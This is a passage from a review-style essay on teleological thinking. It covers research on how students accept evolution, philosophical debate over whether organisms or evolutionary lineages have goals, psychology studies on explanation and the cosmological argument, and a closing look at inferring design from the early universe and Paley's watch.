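Barnes and her colleagues found that different factors predicted students' acceptance of evolution and their understanding of it. At the start of their course, students accepted evolution more if their parents accepted it and if they were less religious, while agreement with explanations based on purpose made no clear difference. Understanding was linked mainly to earlier teaching about evolution and to rejecting explanations based on purpose, and only weakly to religion. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, students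 who accepted evolution more did not understand it better. However, most of these students already accepted evolution, so we can learn little from the study about people who reject it.

These results count against Kampourakis's conjecture that some people reject evolution because organisms look designed to them, and not only because evolution conflicts with their religion. If that were true, students who saw more purposes should have accepted evolution less. Wingert's students showed this link, but it was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for parents' attitudes and other factors. The students' acceptance rose during the course from 100.5 to 106.7 on a scale that ends at 120, but they knew what their teacher hoped for. The physiology students, who did not change, had no reason to feel the same pressure.

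In written reflections, 71 per cent of Wingert's students said they found it hard to think of evolution as having no direction. One accepted natural selection but wondered whether somebody might have created the process to help the fittest survive. This student had not misunderstood how beetles become brown. The formula for the share of brown beetles in each generation would give the same numbers whether or not anyone had intended a world in which beetles vary and birds eat them.

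## Can organisms or evolution properly be said to have goals?

Even biologists who would correct a student for saying that giraffes wanted longer necks often describe animals as wanting or knowing things. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives several examples. Biologists say that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will die anyway and don't want to waste resources on them, and that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring raised instead.

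Saying that a worker bee eats other workers' eggs because it wants the hive to raise the queen's offspring is shorthand. It means that egg-eating helped bees with this habit pass on their genes, partly through the queen's offspring, and doesn't imply that the bee has any such preference. Philosophers call this way of talking agential thinking. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines it as modelling something as making a choice in order to achieve a goal.

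Saying that an animal has a goal means more than saying that its parts and habits have functions. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what they are trying to achieve. A goal belongs to the whole animal, so anyone who speaks of the animal's goal assumes that its parts and habits serve the same end, which may be false.

Okasha, a philosopher of biology, argued in a 2018 book that biologists are often justified in treating an evolved organism as an agent. He thinks they should stop treating natural selection itself as one.

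### When an organism's parts work together

Okasha thinks we can usefully treat an organism as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose. A person's goals mostly fit together, and their actions mostly serve those goals. If the goals conflicted too much, we couldn't say what the person was trying to do. An organism has a similar unity if its traits all evolved because they contributed to the same end, its own survival and reproduction.

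A cactus meets this condition. Its spines keep animals from eating it, its stem stores water, and its flowers produce seeds, all of which help it leave offspring. The cactus has no thoughts, but a biologist who asks what it would "want" in a drier desert can make a sensible guess about how selection would change its descendants.

Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant of the X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so they make no sperm with a Y chromosome and far fewer viable sperm overall. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring and a male with the variant has only 80. Half the ordinary male's sperm carry his X, so about 50 of his offspring inherit it. All the other male's sperm carry his X, so all 80 of his offspring inherit the variant. He has 20 fewer offspring than the ordinary male, but passes on 30 more copies of his X. In males, the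 variant does better than an ordinary X as long as its carriers have more than half as many offspring as other males. The destruction of sperm benefits the variant but not the fly, so it can't be explained as serving a goal of the fly.

A conflict between goals can also come from outside the body. The liver fluke, a parasite, has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. An ant infected with one type of fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. By day the ant looks for food as other ants do, so its behaviour seems to serve two incompatible goals.

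Okasha also imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pups that don't carry it. The gene could spread even though it leaves her with fewer pups. Something similar happens in red fire ants, where workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it.

Such conflicts are the exception because most genes cannot improve on the normal one-in-two chance of getting into a given sperm or egg. They can spread mainly by helping the body that carries them, or that body's relatives, to have more offspring. Genes that share a body and have the same chances of being passed on will tend to produce traits that serve the same end, which is why assuming a single goal usually works.

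In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson doubts that the condition can tell biologists when to stop treating an organism as an agent. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of cells that release energy) stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so this doesn't usually keep the genes from being passed on. Okasha would say that male sterility is a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates it. People also have conflicting goals, and we still treat them as agents.

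Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees. But if a biologist can always say that the plant "tolerates" a trait, that explanation fits every possible result and so predicts none. Okasha's condition at least implies that talk of an organism's goals will probably fail where some genes can reach the next generation by a route that others can't use.

### Mother Nature and Darwinian paranoia

Some writers treat natural selection as a chooser and call it Mother Nature. Okasha objects that this encourages people to think selection aims at ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. According to Wilson, Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness.

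If the sperm-killing X in fruit flies replaced every other X, no male would have any sons, and the population would die out within a generation or two. An agent that cared about the flies would avoid this outcome, but selection has no way to do so, because the variant spreads according to how many copies it leaves now. Some present disadvantage to the variant, or another gene that suppresses it, may prevent the extinction.

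The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distrusts agential thinking more generally. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he accepts that it can be useful but calls it "something of a trap", because people who start to think about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. He borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from the writer Richard Francis for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. On this view, people are so good at thinking about one another that they find stories about scheming agents satisfying even when the stories explain little.

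Dennett replied that this power is what makes the intentional stance useful, since it lets biologists apply their social intelligence to genes and bacteria. He sees no sharp line between real beliefs and beliefs we attribute only for convenience, so he isn't troubled when a biologist mixes literal and figurative talk. He also complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of researchers misled by agential thinking.

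Veit's main example is an experiment in which researchers grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in beakers of broth. Some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that live in the mat and share the oxygen without making glue, so biologists call them cheats. As the cheats multiply, the mat collapses.

Biologists saw cheats as a problem that cooperating groups had to solve. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats might instead help groups to reproduce, because cells without glue can leave a doomed mat and start a new one elsewhere. In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups that had to get rid of them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made Rainey and Kerr's idea harder to think of. The biologist Corina Tarnita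 has proposed calling the two types producers and non-producers.

The example shows less than Veit claims. Rainey and his colleagues used the word "cheat" and still thought of the cheats' useful role. The word may have delayed the idea, but nobody can check how soon biologists with a neutral vocabulary would have had it. As Veit acknowledges, the problem may also be the moral tone of "cheat" rather than the habit of thinking in terms of agents.

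*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) gives better examples. Biologists once thought that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This hid a more complicated situation in which the workers collectively control the queen. In the 1960s, some biologists explained behaviour as being for the good of the species. Critics pointed out that this ignored selection among individuals, since an animal that holds back for the good of others may leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't. In both cases, biologists attributed a goal to the wrong thing or attributed the wrong goal, and so expected animals to behave in ways they don't.

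Veit also worries that agential thinking distorts people's idea of evolution itself. Something can pursue a goal over thousands of generations only if it lasts that long. Genes last, in the form of copies, so a writer who wants an agent with such a goal will tend to choose the gene. Godfrey-Smith objects that selection needs only new individuals that differ from one another and tend to resemble their parents, so nothing has to last across generations.

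### Is agency a real property of living things?

Some biologists now go further and claim that all organisms, including bacteria and plants, really are agents. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh described agency as a living system's ability to help maintain itself by adjusting its structure and activity to its circumstances. They think this idea can help explain things that a focus on genes leaves unexplained, such as where new traits come from.

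In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that the concept of agency in organisms lacks a research programme. They say "goal" has two legitimate meanings in biology. It can refer to an outcome that selection favoured, such as finding a mate, or to a state that an animal represents in its mind, which perhaps only a few species can do. They see nothing shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that would require a third meaning.

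Their test case is a healing wound. Saying that it heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing does not help predict when a wound will fail to heal, or explain why one did. Researchers do better by studying the signals that cause cells to clot, multiply and rebuild tissue, and natural selection can explain why those signals work as well as they do.

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that we can't identify a goal just by watching what an organism does. All animals tend to die, whatever happens to them along the way, but we don't say that death is their goal. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop ulcers and anaemia and die soon after the breeding season. An observer who judged by the animal's welfare would call this self-destructive. To find out whether the behaviour is adaptive, we have to check whether males that behave this way leave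 more offspring.

DiFrisco and Gawne suspect the idea that organisms are agents survives because people readily see intentions. They cite Heider and Simmel's experiment with moving triangles and a proposed inborn tendency to detect agents where there are none. This is the weakest part of their case, since most experiments have failed to find that tendency. They accept that the psychology alone could not show that organisms aren't agents.

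The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, thinks critics of the idea have mistaken agency for a rival to mechanistic explanations, when it is something those explanations need to account for. Biologists still use the word "photosynthesis" although they can describe each chemical reaction, and physicists still say that ice melts although they know what happens to the bonds between its molecules. Ball says agency is likewise a real property of organisms that arises from mechanisms and that evolution produced. He concedes that some of its advocates claim too much for it.

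Ball argues that knowing foxes are adapted to chase hares lets us predict that they will chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will bother, which way the hare will turn, or how either animal weighs its tiredness against the terrain. A theory of agency would explain how organisms combine such information and decide between competing goals. Selection gave the hare this ability, but we still need to study how it works, just as we study how eyes work even though selection produced them.

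Ball is right that selection does not explain how a hare chooses its path. But neuroscientists and animal behaviour researchers already study that, so he still has to show that they would discover more by treating hares, bacteria and plants alike as agents. Biologists can measure photosynthesis by the oxygen a leaf gives off, but they have no agreed measure of agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that no proper theory of agency exists yet, and that the researcher Henry Potter sees the main task as finding ways to measure it. Okasha told the magazine that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about.

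The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the claim that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency. Ball doesn't make that claim, and Sultan denies making it. She told the magazine that her account involves no conscious desire or intention. The remaining question is whether using the word "agency" will lead to discoveries.

Some proposals would at least give researchers something to look for. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, suggests measuring how well a whole solves problems that arise from conflicts among its parts. Solving them sometimes requires the system to give up a short-term gain to reach a better state later. A ball rolling downhill never does this, so the measure would distinguish it from systems that do.

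Bourrat and Barron offer a simpler test of whether something is a candidate for having goals. They ask what would happen if we put it at an arbitrary place in its normal environment. A bacterium would survive and divide, and a honeybee colony would carry on after a beekeeper moved it. A gene or a heart would fail unless someone put it back in exactly the right position, so any goal belongs to the whole it is part of. They admit that the answer depends on which environment we choose.

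They also point out that talk of goals can be useful even for things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" is quicker to read than a full account of muscles and fluids, and biologists have made discoveries by treating a gene as if it were trying to multiply. Such shorthand is useful if it suggests an experiment or saves time, but it becomes harmful when people take it literally or stop looking for the mechanism.

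### Lineages that keep heading the same way

The biologist Daniel McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that most large-scale evolutionary trends have a goal to some degree, although no mind guides them. University courses, by contrast, commonly teach that evolution has no goal.

McShea identifies goal-directed behaviour by two signs, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means returning to a course after being knocked off it, and plasticity means finding that course from many starting points. A sea turtle swimming home to breed shows both. If a current carries it away, it corrects its heading, and it can find its home beach from hundreds of miles away in any direction.

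According to McShea, such behaviour nearly always depends on a field, a physical structure larger than the thing it guides. The turtle's brain matters, but the information about the beach's location comes from the Earth's magnetic field. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is the changing concentration of food in the water. Because the field is already present, it removes the old puzzle of how a future goal can affect present behaviour.

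In evolution, a lineage moves within a field made up of its surroundings, including predators, climate and food. McShea's example is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and those that flew risked being blown out to sea. Their descendants became flightless. The sea later covered the island and wiped them out. After the sea fell, rails from Madagascar settled there again, and their descendants also became flightless.

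No rail was trying to lose its ability to fly, and the outcome was not inevitable. A goal-directed process can fail, as when a turtle dies on the way home. McShea doesn't count a trend as goal-directed if it comes from probability alone. If traits in many lineages changed at random, as often upwards as downwards, the highest value would tend to rise as the lineages spread out, even though nothing was steering any of them.

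McShea's definition is very broad. A ball that rolls around a bowl and settles at the bottom is persistent and plastic, and he accepts that it is slightly goal-directed. Okasha objects that behaviour alone does not determine what the goal is. The rails' lineage might have been heading for flightlessness, for safety from the wind, or for whatever left the most offspring, and the same history fits all three. Persistence and plasticity also cannot explain how a salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched when that stream has dried up. McShea could say that the fish is still following a field, such as the smell of the water, but then the field is not the goal.

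The rail is also weaker evidence of plasticity than McShea suggests. Both populations came from the same species and reached the same island, so they started from nearly the same point. Unrelated birds that became flightless on different predator-free islands would be better evidence.

McShea admits that his account restates natural selection. Anyone who knew about selection could have predicted that the second group of rails would tend to lose flight. The restatement lets researchers compare very different systems by how strong the field is or how reliably a thing returns to its course. It gives no reason to think that somebody chose the goal, since the ball in the bowl has a goal in the same sense.

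### Finding out whether a goal is real

With animals, the question is often whether they have minds at all, and experimenters can sometimes answer it. Anthony Dickinson, who studies learning in animals, proposed a test for rats that press a lever to get food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat. If the rat keeps pressing as before, it was acting from habit. If it presses less, the value of the food was controlling its behavior. Dickinson also requires the animal to notice when the food starts to depend on a different action. He thinks rats pass both tests, though Okasha considers the second too strict.

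Other animals only seem to plan. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appear to survey the route in advance. Experiments described by Okasha found that they instead keep choosing a direction by whether they can see horizontal lines, a rule that leads them to the prey in their natural surroundings. Someone who thought the spider was planning would wrongly expect it to reach its prey even where this rule fails.

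An animal's immediate goal can also differ from the reason its behaviour evolved. Some freshwater plankton move up and down through the day so that the light around them stays about the same. Experimenters can show this by moving the light. But steady light probably isn't what helped their ancestors survive. Okasha suggests that staying in dim water hid them from predators. To test that, a biologist would have to compare how many plankton survive at different depths.

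These experiments work because someone has said what would happen if the goal were different. The claim that cactus spines are for keeping animals away can be tested in the same way without assuming a mind, because it implies that cactuses with fewer spines left fewer offspring where animals grazed. The claim that a rat wants food does attribute a mental state, and the rat's reaction to spoiled food is evidence for it. The claim that a wound heals because of the organism's agency cannot be tested until someone can measure agency separately from healing. Saying that natural selection chose a trait so that a species would survive attributes foresight to selection, and the sperm-killing chromosome shows that selection has none.

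## How do people explain the origin of the universe?

People have been explaining the origin of the universe for thousands of years, some by what a maker intended and others without a maker. Nobody can test these explanations by comparing this universe with others that began differently, as a biologist can compare brown beetles with green ones to test whether hiding helped the brown ones to spread.

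### A craftsman, a command and a whirl

In Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, the main speaker explains the world by what its maker thought and wanted. The maker was a divine craftsman who was good and free of envy, so he wanted everything to be as much like himself as possible. He found matter moving in disorder, judged that order was better, and arranged it by copying an eternal model. He gave the world a soul and a mind because he thought a thing with intelligence was better than one without, and he made the sun, moon and planets to measure time. But materials limited what the craftsman and the lesser gods who helped him could make. Thick bone and flesh around the head would have helped people live longer but dulled their senses, so the lesser gods, who built the human body, chose a shorter and better life for people. The speaker calls this only a likely account,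 and Plato's own pupils disagreed about whether he meant literally that the world was made.

In the first chapter of Genesis, God meets no resistance as he makes the world. Over six days he creates light by command and then makes the sky, land, plants, sun, moon, animals and people. He puts the sun and moon in the sky to light the earth and mark the seasons, gives people and animals plants to eat, and sees that what he has made is good. The chapter gives purposes for many things in the world but none for the world as a whole. According to Bockmuehl's *Introduction*, Jews and Christians have always treated the chapter's opening sentence as a foundational statement about how we got here, but religious and scientific thinkers have struggled to agree on what it means. Readers also dispute whether God makes the world from nothing or, like Plato's craftsman, arranges what was already there.

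The Greek atomists Leucippus and Democritus explained the world without a maker in the fifth century BC. They thought that infinitely many indivisible particles move through endless empty space. In their account, many of these particles occasionally collide and form a whirl, which sorts them by size and shape until an earth collects in the middle with a sky around it. They believed this had happened countless times, and that some of the resulting worlds had no sun or moon, and others no animals or plants. The Roman poet Lucretius, a later atomist, added that particles colliding and combining in every possible way for long enough will eventually fall into an arrangement like ours. He also thought the world had too many faults, such as deserts and wild beasts, for gods to have made it for us.

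The atomists thought the world had an explanation. In his one surviving sentence, Leucippus wrote that nothing happens at random, but everything for a reason and by necessity. Aristotle complained that Democritus stopped looking for explanations too early, because he thought it was enough that things had always happened this way. The ancients were therefore disputing two separate questions, whether everything must have an explanation and whether the explanation of the world is somebody's intention. Psychologists have recently asked ordinary people both questions.

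### Must there be an explanation?

The principle of sufficient reason is the claim that every fact has an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason*, anyone who accepts it without restriction has to reject brute facts, which hold for no reason. People can be curious about why something happened, or expect to find out, without accepting the principle. To test whether people accept it, researchers therefore have to ask them whether there *must* be an explanation, even one that nobody will ever know.

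In four studies with 1,007 American adults, Partington, Vesga and Nichols tested whether people think facts must have explanations (*The Principle of Sufficient Reason in ordinary cognition*). Nichols and Steinberg (2025) describe the questions in *Is the cosmological argument intuitive?* Participants read a fact, such as that balloons lose helium, and those who accepted it rated whether there must be an explanation for it. They generally agreed that there must be. They agreed more strongly that there must be an explanation for why ancient people built Stonehenge than that we could ever know it. They also thought there must be a reason why a woman in a photograph enjoyed holding her dog, although they saw little value in finding it out. The answers were similar for facts chosen at random from Wikipedia, and Nichols found the same pattern among adults in New Delhi with little or no schooling.

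People agreed with the general statement as well as with the particular cases. They might have agreed on the cases without holding any general principle, because nearly every fact about balloons and monuments does have an explanation. Their agreement was also selective, since the studies in *Explaining value* found adults less willing to say that moral and aesthetic claims must have an explanation.

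Children give similar answers. In *But Why?*, Flanagan, Vesga and colleagues (2025) read 80 children aged six to nine statements about subjects from physics to the supernatural. For each statement, the child sided either with someone who thought there must be an explanation, even if we don't know it, or with someone who thought there might not be one. Children of all ages sided with the first person, except that those aged seven to nine did not think coincidences needed an explanation. Six-year-olds treated coincidences like everything else, so they may just have liked the idea of an explanation, whereas the older children seem to have considered each case.

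Partington and his co-authors also found that people tended to agree that there must be an explanation for why the universe exists, and that those who believed in God tended to agree that there must be one for God's existence too. They were less confident that we could know these explanations. This fits with an earlier finding by Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo. *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery* (2020) reports that believers and non-believers alike thought "it's a mystery" was a better answer to religious questions than to scientific ones.

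The principle that every fact has an explanation may be false, however natural it seems. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that it would make every fact necessary, and *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation* (Blado, 2024) discusses his argument. Van Inwagen considered the collection of all facts that could have been otherwise and asked what explains it. If the explanation could also have been otherwise, it belongs to the collection and would have to help explain itself. If it could not have been otherwise, and an explanation guarantees what it explains, then nothing in the collection could have been otherwise either, which is a contradiction. A defender of the principle can reply that an explanation doesn't have to guarantee what it explains. A dropped cigarette can explain a forest fire, although most dropped cigarettes don't start one.

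### From an explanation to God

The cosmological argument infers that God exists from the need to explain why anything else does. Nichols and Steinberg use a version by Émilie Du Châtelet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. She held that everything has a reason for existing, either in itself or in something else. A contingent thing, which might not have existed, must have its reason in something else. If that other thing is also contingent, it needs a reason outside itself too, and adding more contingent things to the chain doesn't remove this need. She concluded that the chain must rest on something that contains the reason for its own existence and could not have failed to exist, which she identified with God. On this view, God's existence needs no outside explanation, just as a triangle's having three sides needs none.

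Nichols and Steinberg tested whether people think God has to exist. In surveys of 187 and 180 American adults, people generally accepted that there could be a universe without God, but not one where 1 does not equal 1. Believers tended to think a universe without God was impossible, although in the second survey this tendency was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People were about evenly divided on whether there could be a universe where some things exist for no reason, so they don't seem to think the principle of sufficient reason has to hold everywhere.

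The researchers then asked people who thought a universe without God was impossible why they thought so. Of 25 usable answers, 24 pointed to something other than God, as in "Who made the universe then?" When other participants explained why 1 must equal 1, 24 of 25 usable answers appealed only to what the number or the idea of equality is. But the believers may have been giving their reasons for believing in God rather than the reason God exists. So in the last study, the researchers asked 49 religious people what explains God's existence if God explains the universe's. Only one gave the philosophers' answer, and two more may have meant it when they wrote that God has always existed. Others didn't know, or wrote that God exists to guide people. One wrote, "God doesn't have a reason for existing. He just is", which gives up the demand for an explanation, which is what leads to God in the first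 place.

Nichols and Steinberg conclude that the demand for an explanation is intuitive but the cosmological argument is not, though they add that the argument could still be sound. Their result applies only to arguments that need a self-explaining God. Another version holds that whatever *begins* to exist has a cause and that the universe began. In that version, God needs no cause because God never began, so the participants who wrote that God has always existed gave the right reply. Someone can also find the first half of an argument persuasive without ever considering the second. One participant called the question about God excellent and admitted never having thought of it. The studies also did not measure how many people think God explains the universe, because the final question assumed it.

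### What people name as the cause

The psychologist Olivera Petrovich has studied how children in Britain and Japan explain the origin of things. In an interview reprinted in *In the beginning* (Goroncy, 2008), she describes asking children to choose whether God was responsible, people were, or nobody knows. Japanese children mostly chose God, as British children did. Petrovich found this remarkable because Shinto does not treat creation as something God does, and her Japanese assistants told her that people there don't think of God as a creator. She concluded that the children had worked out the idea from their own experience.

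But the children weren't offered a natural cause as an answer. A child who knew that people didn't make the sun, and who didn't want to admit to not knowing, could only choose God. Japanese children may also have heard about makers, since Japan's oldest chronicles tell how two gods produced its islands, and Christian stories are easy to find there. The children also didn't have to think about the universe. The American Spectator's *Are Children ‘Hardwired’ to Believe in God?* describes a study by Petrovich in which they explained photographs of natural and man-made objects.

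Petrovich (2018), in *Natural-Theological Understanding from Childhood to Adulthood*, also asked about the origin of matter. Children in both countries chose whether matter had begun or had always existed, and then whether God or matter came first. Adults could also answer "neither" to the first question, and then chose whether God created matter, designed it or had no role. The two nationalities answered similarly, and Petrovich infers that even children have an idea of an ultimate cause. She regards religious thinking as a basic part of the human mind, whereas Kelemen thinks it grows out of understanding people.

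These questions are better than the earlier ones because they separate a beginning from a maker. Someone could answer, like Democritus, that matter has always existed, or agree with Plato that God only designed what was already there. But the questions still introduce God before the child has mentioned him. The book labels the children's first two options "never began (eternal)" and "began (created)", and if the children heard them in that form, they could not choose a beginning without a creation. Similar answers in Britain and Japan suggest that the idea is widespread, but the children may still have been taught it.

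Adults who can name a natural cause usually do. In the survey reported in *Theories of God*, 49 per cent of participants credited the Big Bang alone with the origin of the universe, 13 per cent God alone, and 38 per cent both. Two-thirds of those who chose both reconciled them by giving each a role, for instance by saying that God created the Big Bang. In *Scientific and Religious Explanations, Together and Apart*, Davoodi and Lombrozo asked American adults to answer in their own words and had other people classify the answers. For the universe, 54 per cent of the judgements were "scientific", 26 per cent "religious" and 12 per cent "both", a label given, for example, to an answer that began "God booted up the system."

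These figures don't support the idea that everyone's first thought about the universe is of a maker, but they don't rule it out, since adults have heard of the Big Bang and may be repeating what they learned. Some may also think the question is about how the universe developed, which the Big Bang explains, rather than why it exists at all.

### Evidence and comfort

In *Explaining the Existential* (2022), the same two researchers, Davoodi and Lombrozo, ran three studies with 1,647 American adults to find out what people get from scientific and religious explanations. In the first, 501 people each rated one explanation of the universe, of suffering or of what happens after death. On average, they thought scientific explanations had more evidence behind them and religious ones gave more comfort and moral guidance. The most religious participants, however, thought the evidence for both kinds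 was about equally strong.

The second study, with 652 people, dealt only with the universe. Each participant rated either two scientific answers or two religious ones. The scientific answers were the Big Bang and a Big Bang in one of many universes. One religious answer was that God set creation in motion billions of years ago, and the other was that he made everything in six days less than 10,000 years ago. Participants rated how strongly they believed each answer on a five-point scale, then rated its evidence and logic, as well as its comfort and other personal benefits.

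| For each extra point of belief in the answer | Scientific answer | Religious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in rated evidence and logic | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Rise in rated comfort and other benefits | 0.39 | 0.49 |

People thus saw whatever they believed as both supported by evidence and comforting, and the difference between science and religion was modest. The study can't show whether people believe an answer because it comforts them or find it comforting because they believe it.

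In the third study, 494 people wrote their own explanation of one of the three subjects. They were asked to make it either comforting, logical and based on evidence, or clear and grammatical. By their own ratings, people asked for comfort wrote more religious explanations and people asked for evidence wrote more scientific ones, whether the subject was the universe, death or suffering. This makes it risky to assume that a single answer shows what a person really thinks. When a friendly adult asks a child where the world came from, the child may be trying to give a true answer, a nice one, or the one the adult seems to want.

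### For whose benefit?

In Genesis, the sun and moon have a purpose that serves people, while Lucretius objected to the idea that gods had made the world for us. In five studies with a total of 1,788 participants, Preston and Shin (2020, *Anthropocentric biases in teleological thinking*) tested whether people are more likely to see design in nature when it benefits humans.

In the first study, 137 people judged statements as true or false. One group read 14 statements that gave nature a purpose benefiting people or the Earth, such as that trees make oxygen so that people can breathe. The other group read the same statements with another beneficiary, such as leopards or Venus. The first group accepted 45 per cent of the statements and the second accepted 20 per cent. For example, 63 per cent agreed that the Sun produces heat to keep the Earth warm, but only 20 per cent agreed when the planet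 was Venus, which the Sun also warms. Religious people accepted more of the statements than non-religious people, but the gap between the two groups of statements was about the same for religious and non-religious people.

A second study, of 303 people, found a similar gap, 59 against 33 per cent, and hurrying people made no difference to it. Preston and Shin take this to mean that people don't try to hold the bias back. But this was a weak test, because the hurried group took about eight seconds per statement, compared with about ten for the others. Kelemen's physical scientists had 3.2 seconds.

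People know that the ozone layer protects them but may never have thought about what it does for giraffes, so the next two studies told some participants about the benefits to animals. People who had read nothing about benefits agreed more strongly that the ozone layer developed to protect humans than that it developed to protect giraffes, by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who had read that it protects giraffes, the gap was half a point. Not knowing how other species benefit thus explains much of the gap but apparently not all of it.

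The last study used a little-known benefit of Jupiter, whose gravity draws in comets and asteroids that might otherwise hit the Earth. Preston and Shin excluded people who already knew this, which left 419, and told some of the rest that Jupiter protects the Earth, or all the inner planets. Nobody read anything about humans or animals. Participants still agreed more that Jupiter's gravity developed to protect humans (3.35 on average) than to protect cows, bears, ducks and other animals (2.24). Both averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so on average participants disagreed with both claims, but less strongly with the one about humans.

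People also have a simpler reason to reject the statements about animals. "The ozone layer developed to protect giraffes" suggests that it developed for giraffes in particular, which is odd, whereas people often use "us" to mean all life on Earth. Asking about several animals, as the last two studies did, does not solve this, because each statement still names one kind. A statement about all life on Earth would have been a useful comparison. If people preferred it to the one about humans, the bias would be towards life in general rather than our own species.

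### Rocks, animals and the universe

Preston and Shin suggest that the same bias makes the universe as a whole seem designed for intelligent life, but their studies did not test this. The closest design statements were about the Sun, Jupiter and exploding stars, and none was about how the universe began. One study asked people whether the universe is fine-tuned for life, but only as part of a measure of their religious attitudes.

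Most of the psychology that writers apply to cosmic origins comes from studies of particular things in nature, not of the universe as a whole. Kelemen and later researchers asked children about things such as clouds and the first bird, and other studies tested scientists, Alzheimer's patients and atheists answering under time pressure. The review *Religion and Morality* treats the preference for explaining things by their purpose as a possible foundation of religion, and its evidence includes children's answers about pointy rocks.

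Only a handful of studies have examined what people think about the universe itself: Petrovich's questions about matter, the survey in *Theories of God*, the work of Davoodi and Lombrozo, and that of Nichols with Partington, Vesga and Steinberg. They provide good evidence that people think the universe must have an explanation, and some evidence that many people name God, at least when God is among the options. They provide almost no evidence that people see a *purpose* in the universe by default, because participants were asked what caused the universe or how good an explanation was, not what the universe is for. One participant in Nichols and Steinberg's research did mention, unprompted, the "purposefulness" of the universe as a sign of a designer, but that was one person explaining why God exists.

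Nobody seems to have asked children why there is a universe, before mentioning God or any purpose, and then checked whether those who see purposes in rocks and rivers also see one there. The result is hard to guess from the answers about rocks. Children found a purpose for a pointy rock by looking at the animals around it, and a river suits the fish that live in it, but the universe has nothing around it to benefit. Anyone who gives it a purpose has to choose a beneficiary inside it, such as human beings, or suppose that a maker outside it wanted it for his own reasons.

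## Can intentions be read into the early universe?

People usually read one another's intentions well for several reasons. They can see behaviour adjust to obstacles, as when the small circle jumped over the barrier. They can compare cases, so someone who sees a friend patting coat pockets at a front door can recall others who did the same while looking for keys. They know what people tend to want. And what the person does next can prove them wrong, as when Sally walks to the basket.

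An inference about intention can be sound without all of these kinds of evidence. Archaeologists will never see the maker of a flint hand axe work around a problem or pick the axe up. They are still sure that somebody shaped it, because they can compare it with flints that living people have chipped and they know why people want sharp edges.

### What physicists know about the beginning

The universe has been expanding and cooling for about 13.8 billion years from a hot, dense state. Astronomers can still detect a faint microwave glow from when the universe was about 380,000 years old. Helium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, formed in the first few minutes. *The First Three Seconds* (Allahverdi, Amin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the amounts depended closely on how fast the universe was expanding, and that the measured amounts agree very well with the standard calculation. Physicists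 are therefore confident about conditions from about one second onward.

Cosmologists know less about the universe's first second. According to *Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2019), experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, show how matter behaves at the temperatures the universe had at about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds (a ten-billionth of a second). *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) notes that some authorities put the limit of established physics at 10⁻⁴ seconds and others at 10⁻¹¹. Most cosmologists think that a burst of accelerating expansion called inflation came even earlier. Inflation fits the measurements of the microwave glow, but other theories remain possible, and Allahverdi and colleagues stress that observations provide little information about the interval between inflation and the first second.

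Nobody knows whether there was a first moment. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 1,675 people who answered an open poll run by *Physics Magazine*. About 68 per cent took "the big bang" to mean a hot, dense state from which everything evolved, and 20 per cent took it to mean a singularity and a beginning of time. The respondents were not a random sample of physicists, but 68 per cent of the scientists at an earlier conference had also chosen the hot, dense state.

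People infer one another's intentions from cues that the early universe mostly lacks. Its matter followed the same laws whether or not life would result, and nothing in its history looks like a detour around an obstacle. We have no other universe to compare it with. Its later expansion and cooling can't show that we have misread an intention, because they would look the same with or without a plan. Believers may point to revelations or miracles as a designer's later acts, but the evidence for those would have to come from history rather than cosmology. Anyone inferring an intention from the early universe itself must therefore compare it with something other than a universe, or claim to know what a maker of universes would want.

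### Paley's watch and Hume's house

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley made the best-known comparison. If he found a stone on a heath, he could suppose it had always lain there. He could not suppose this of a watch, because its parts fit together to move a pointer at a steady rate, and would not do so if they were shaped or arranged differently. He concluded that somebody must have intended it to tell the time.

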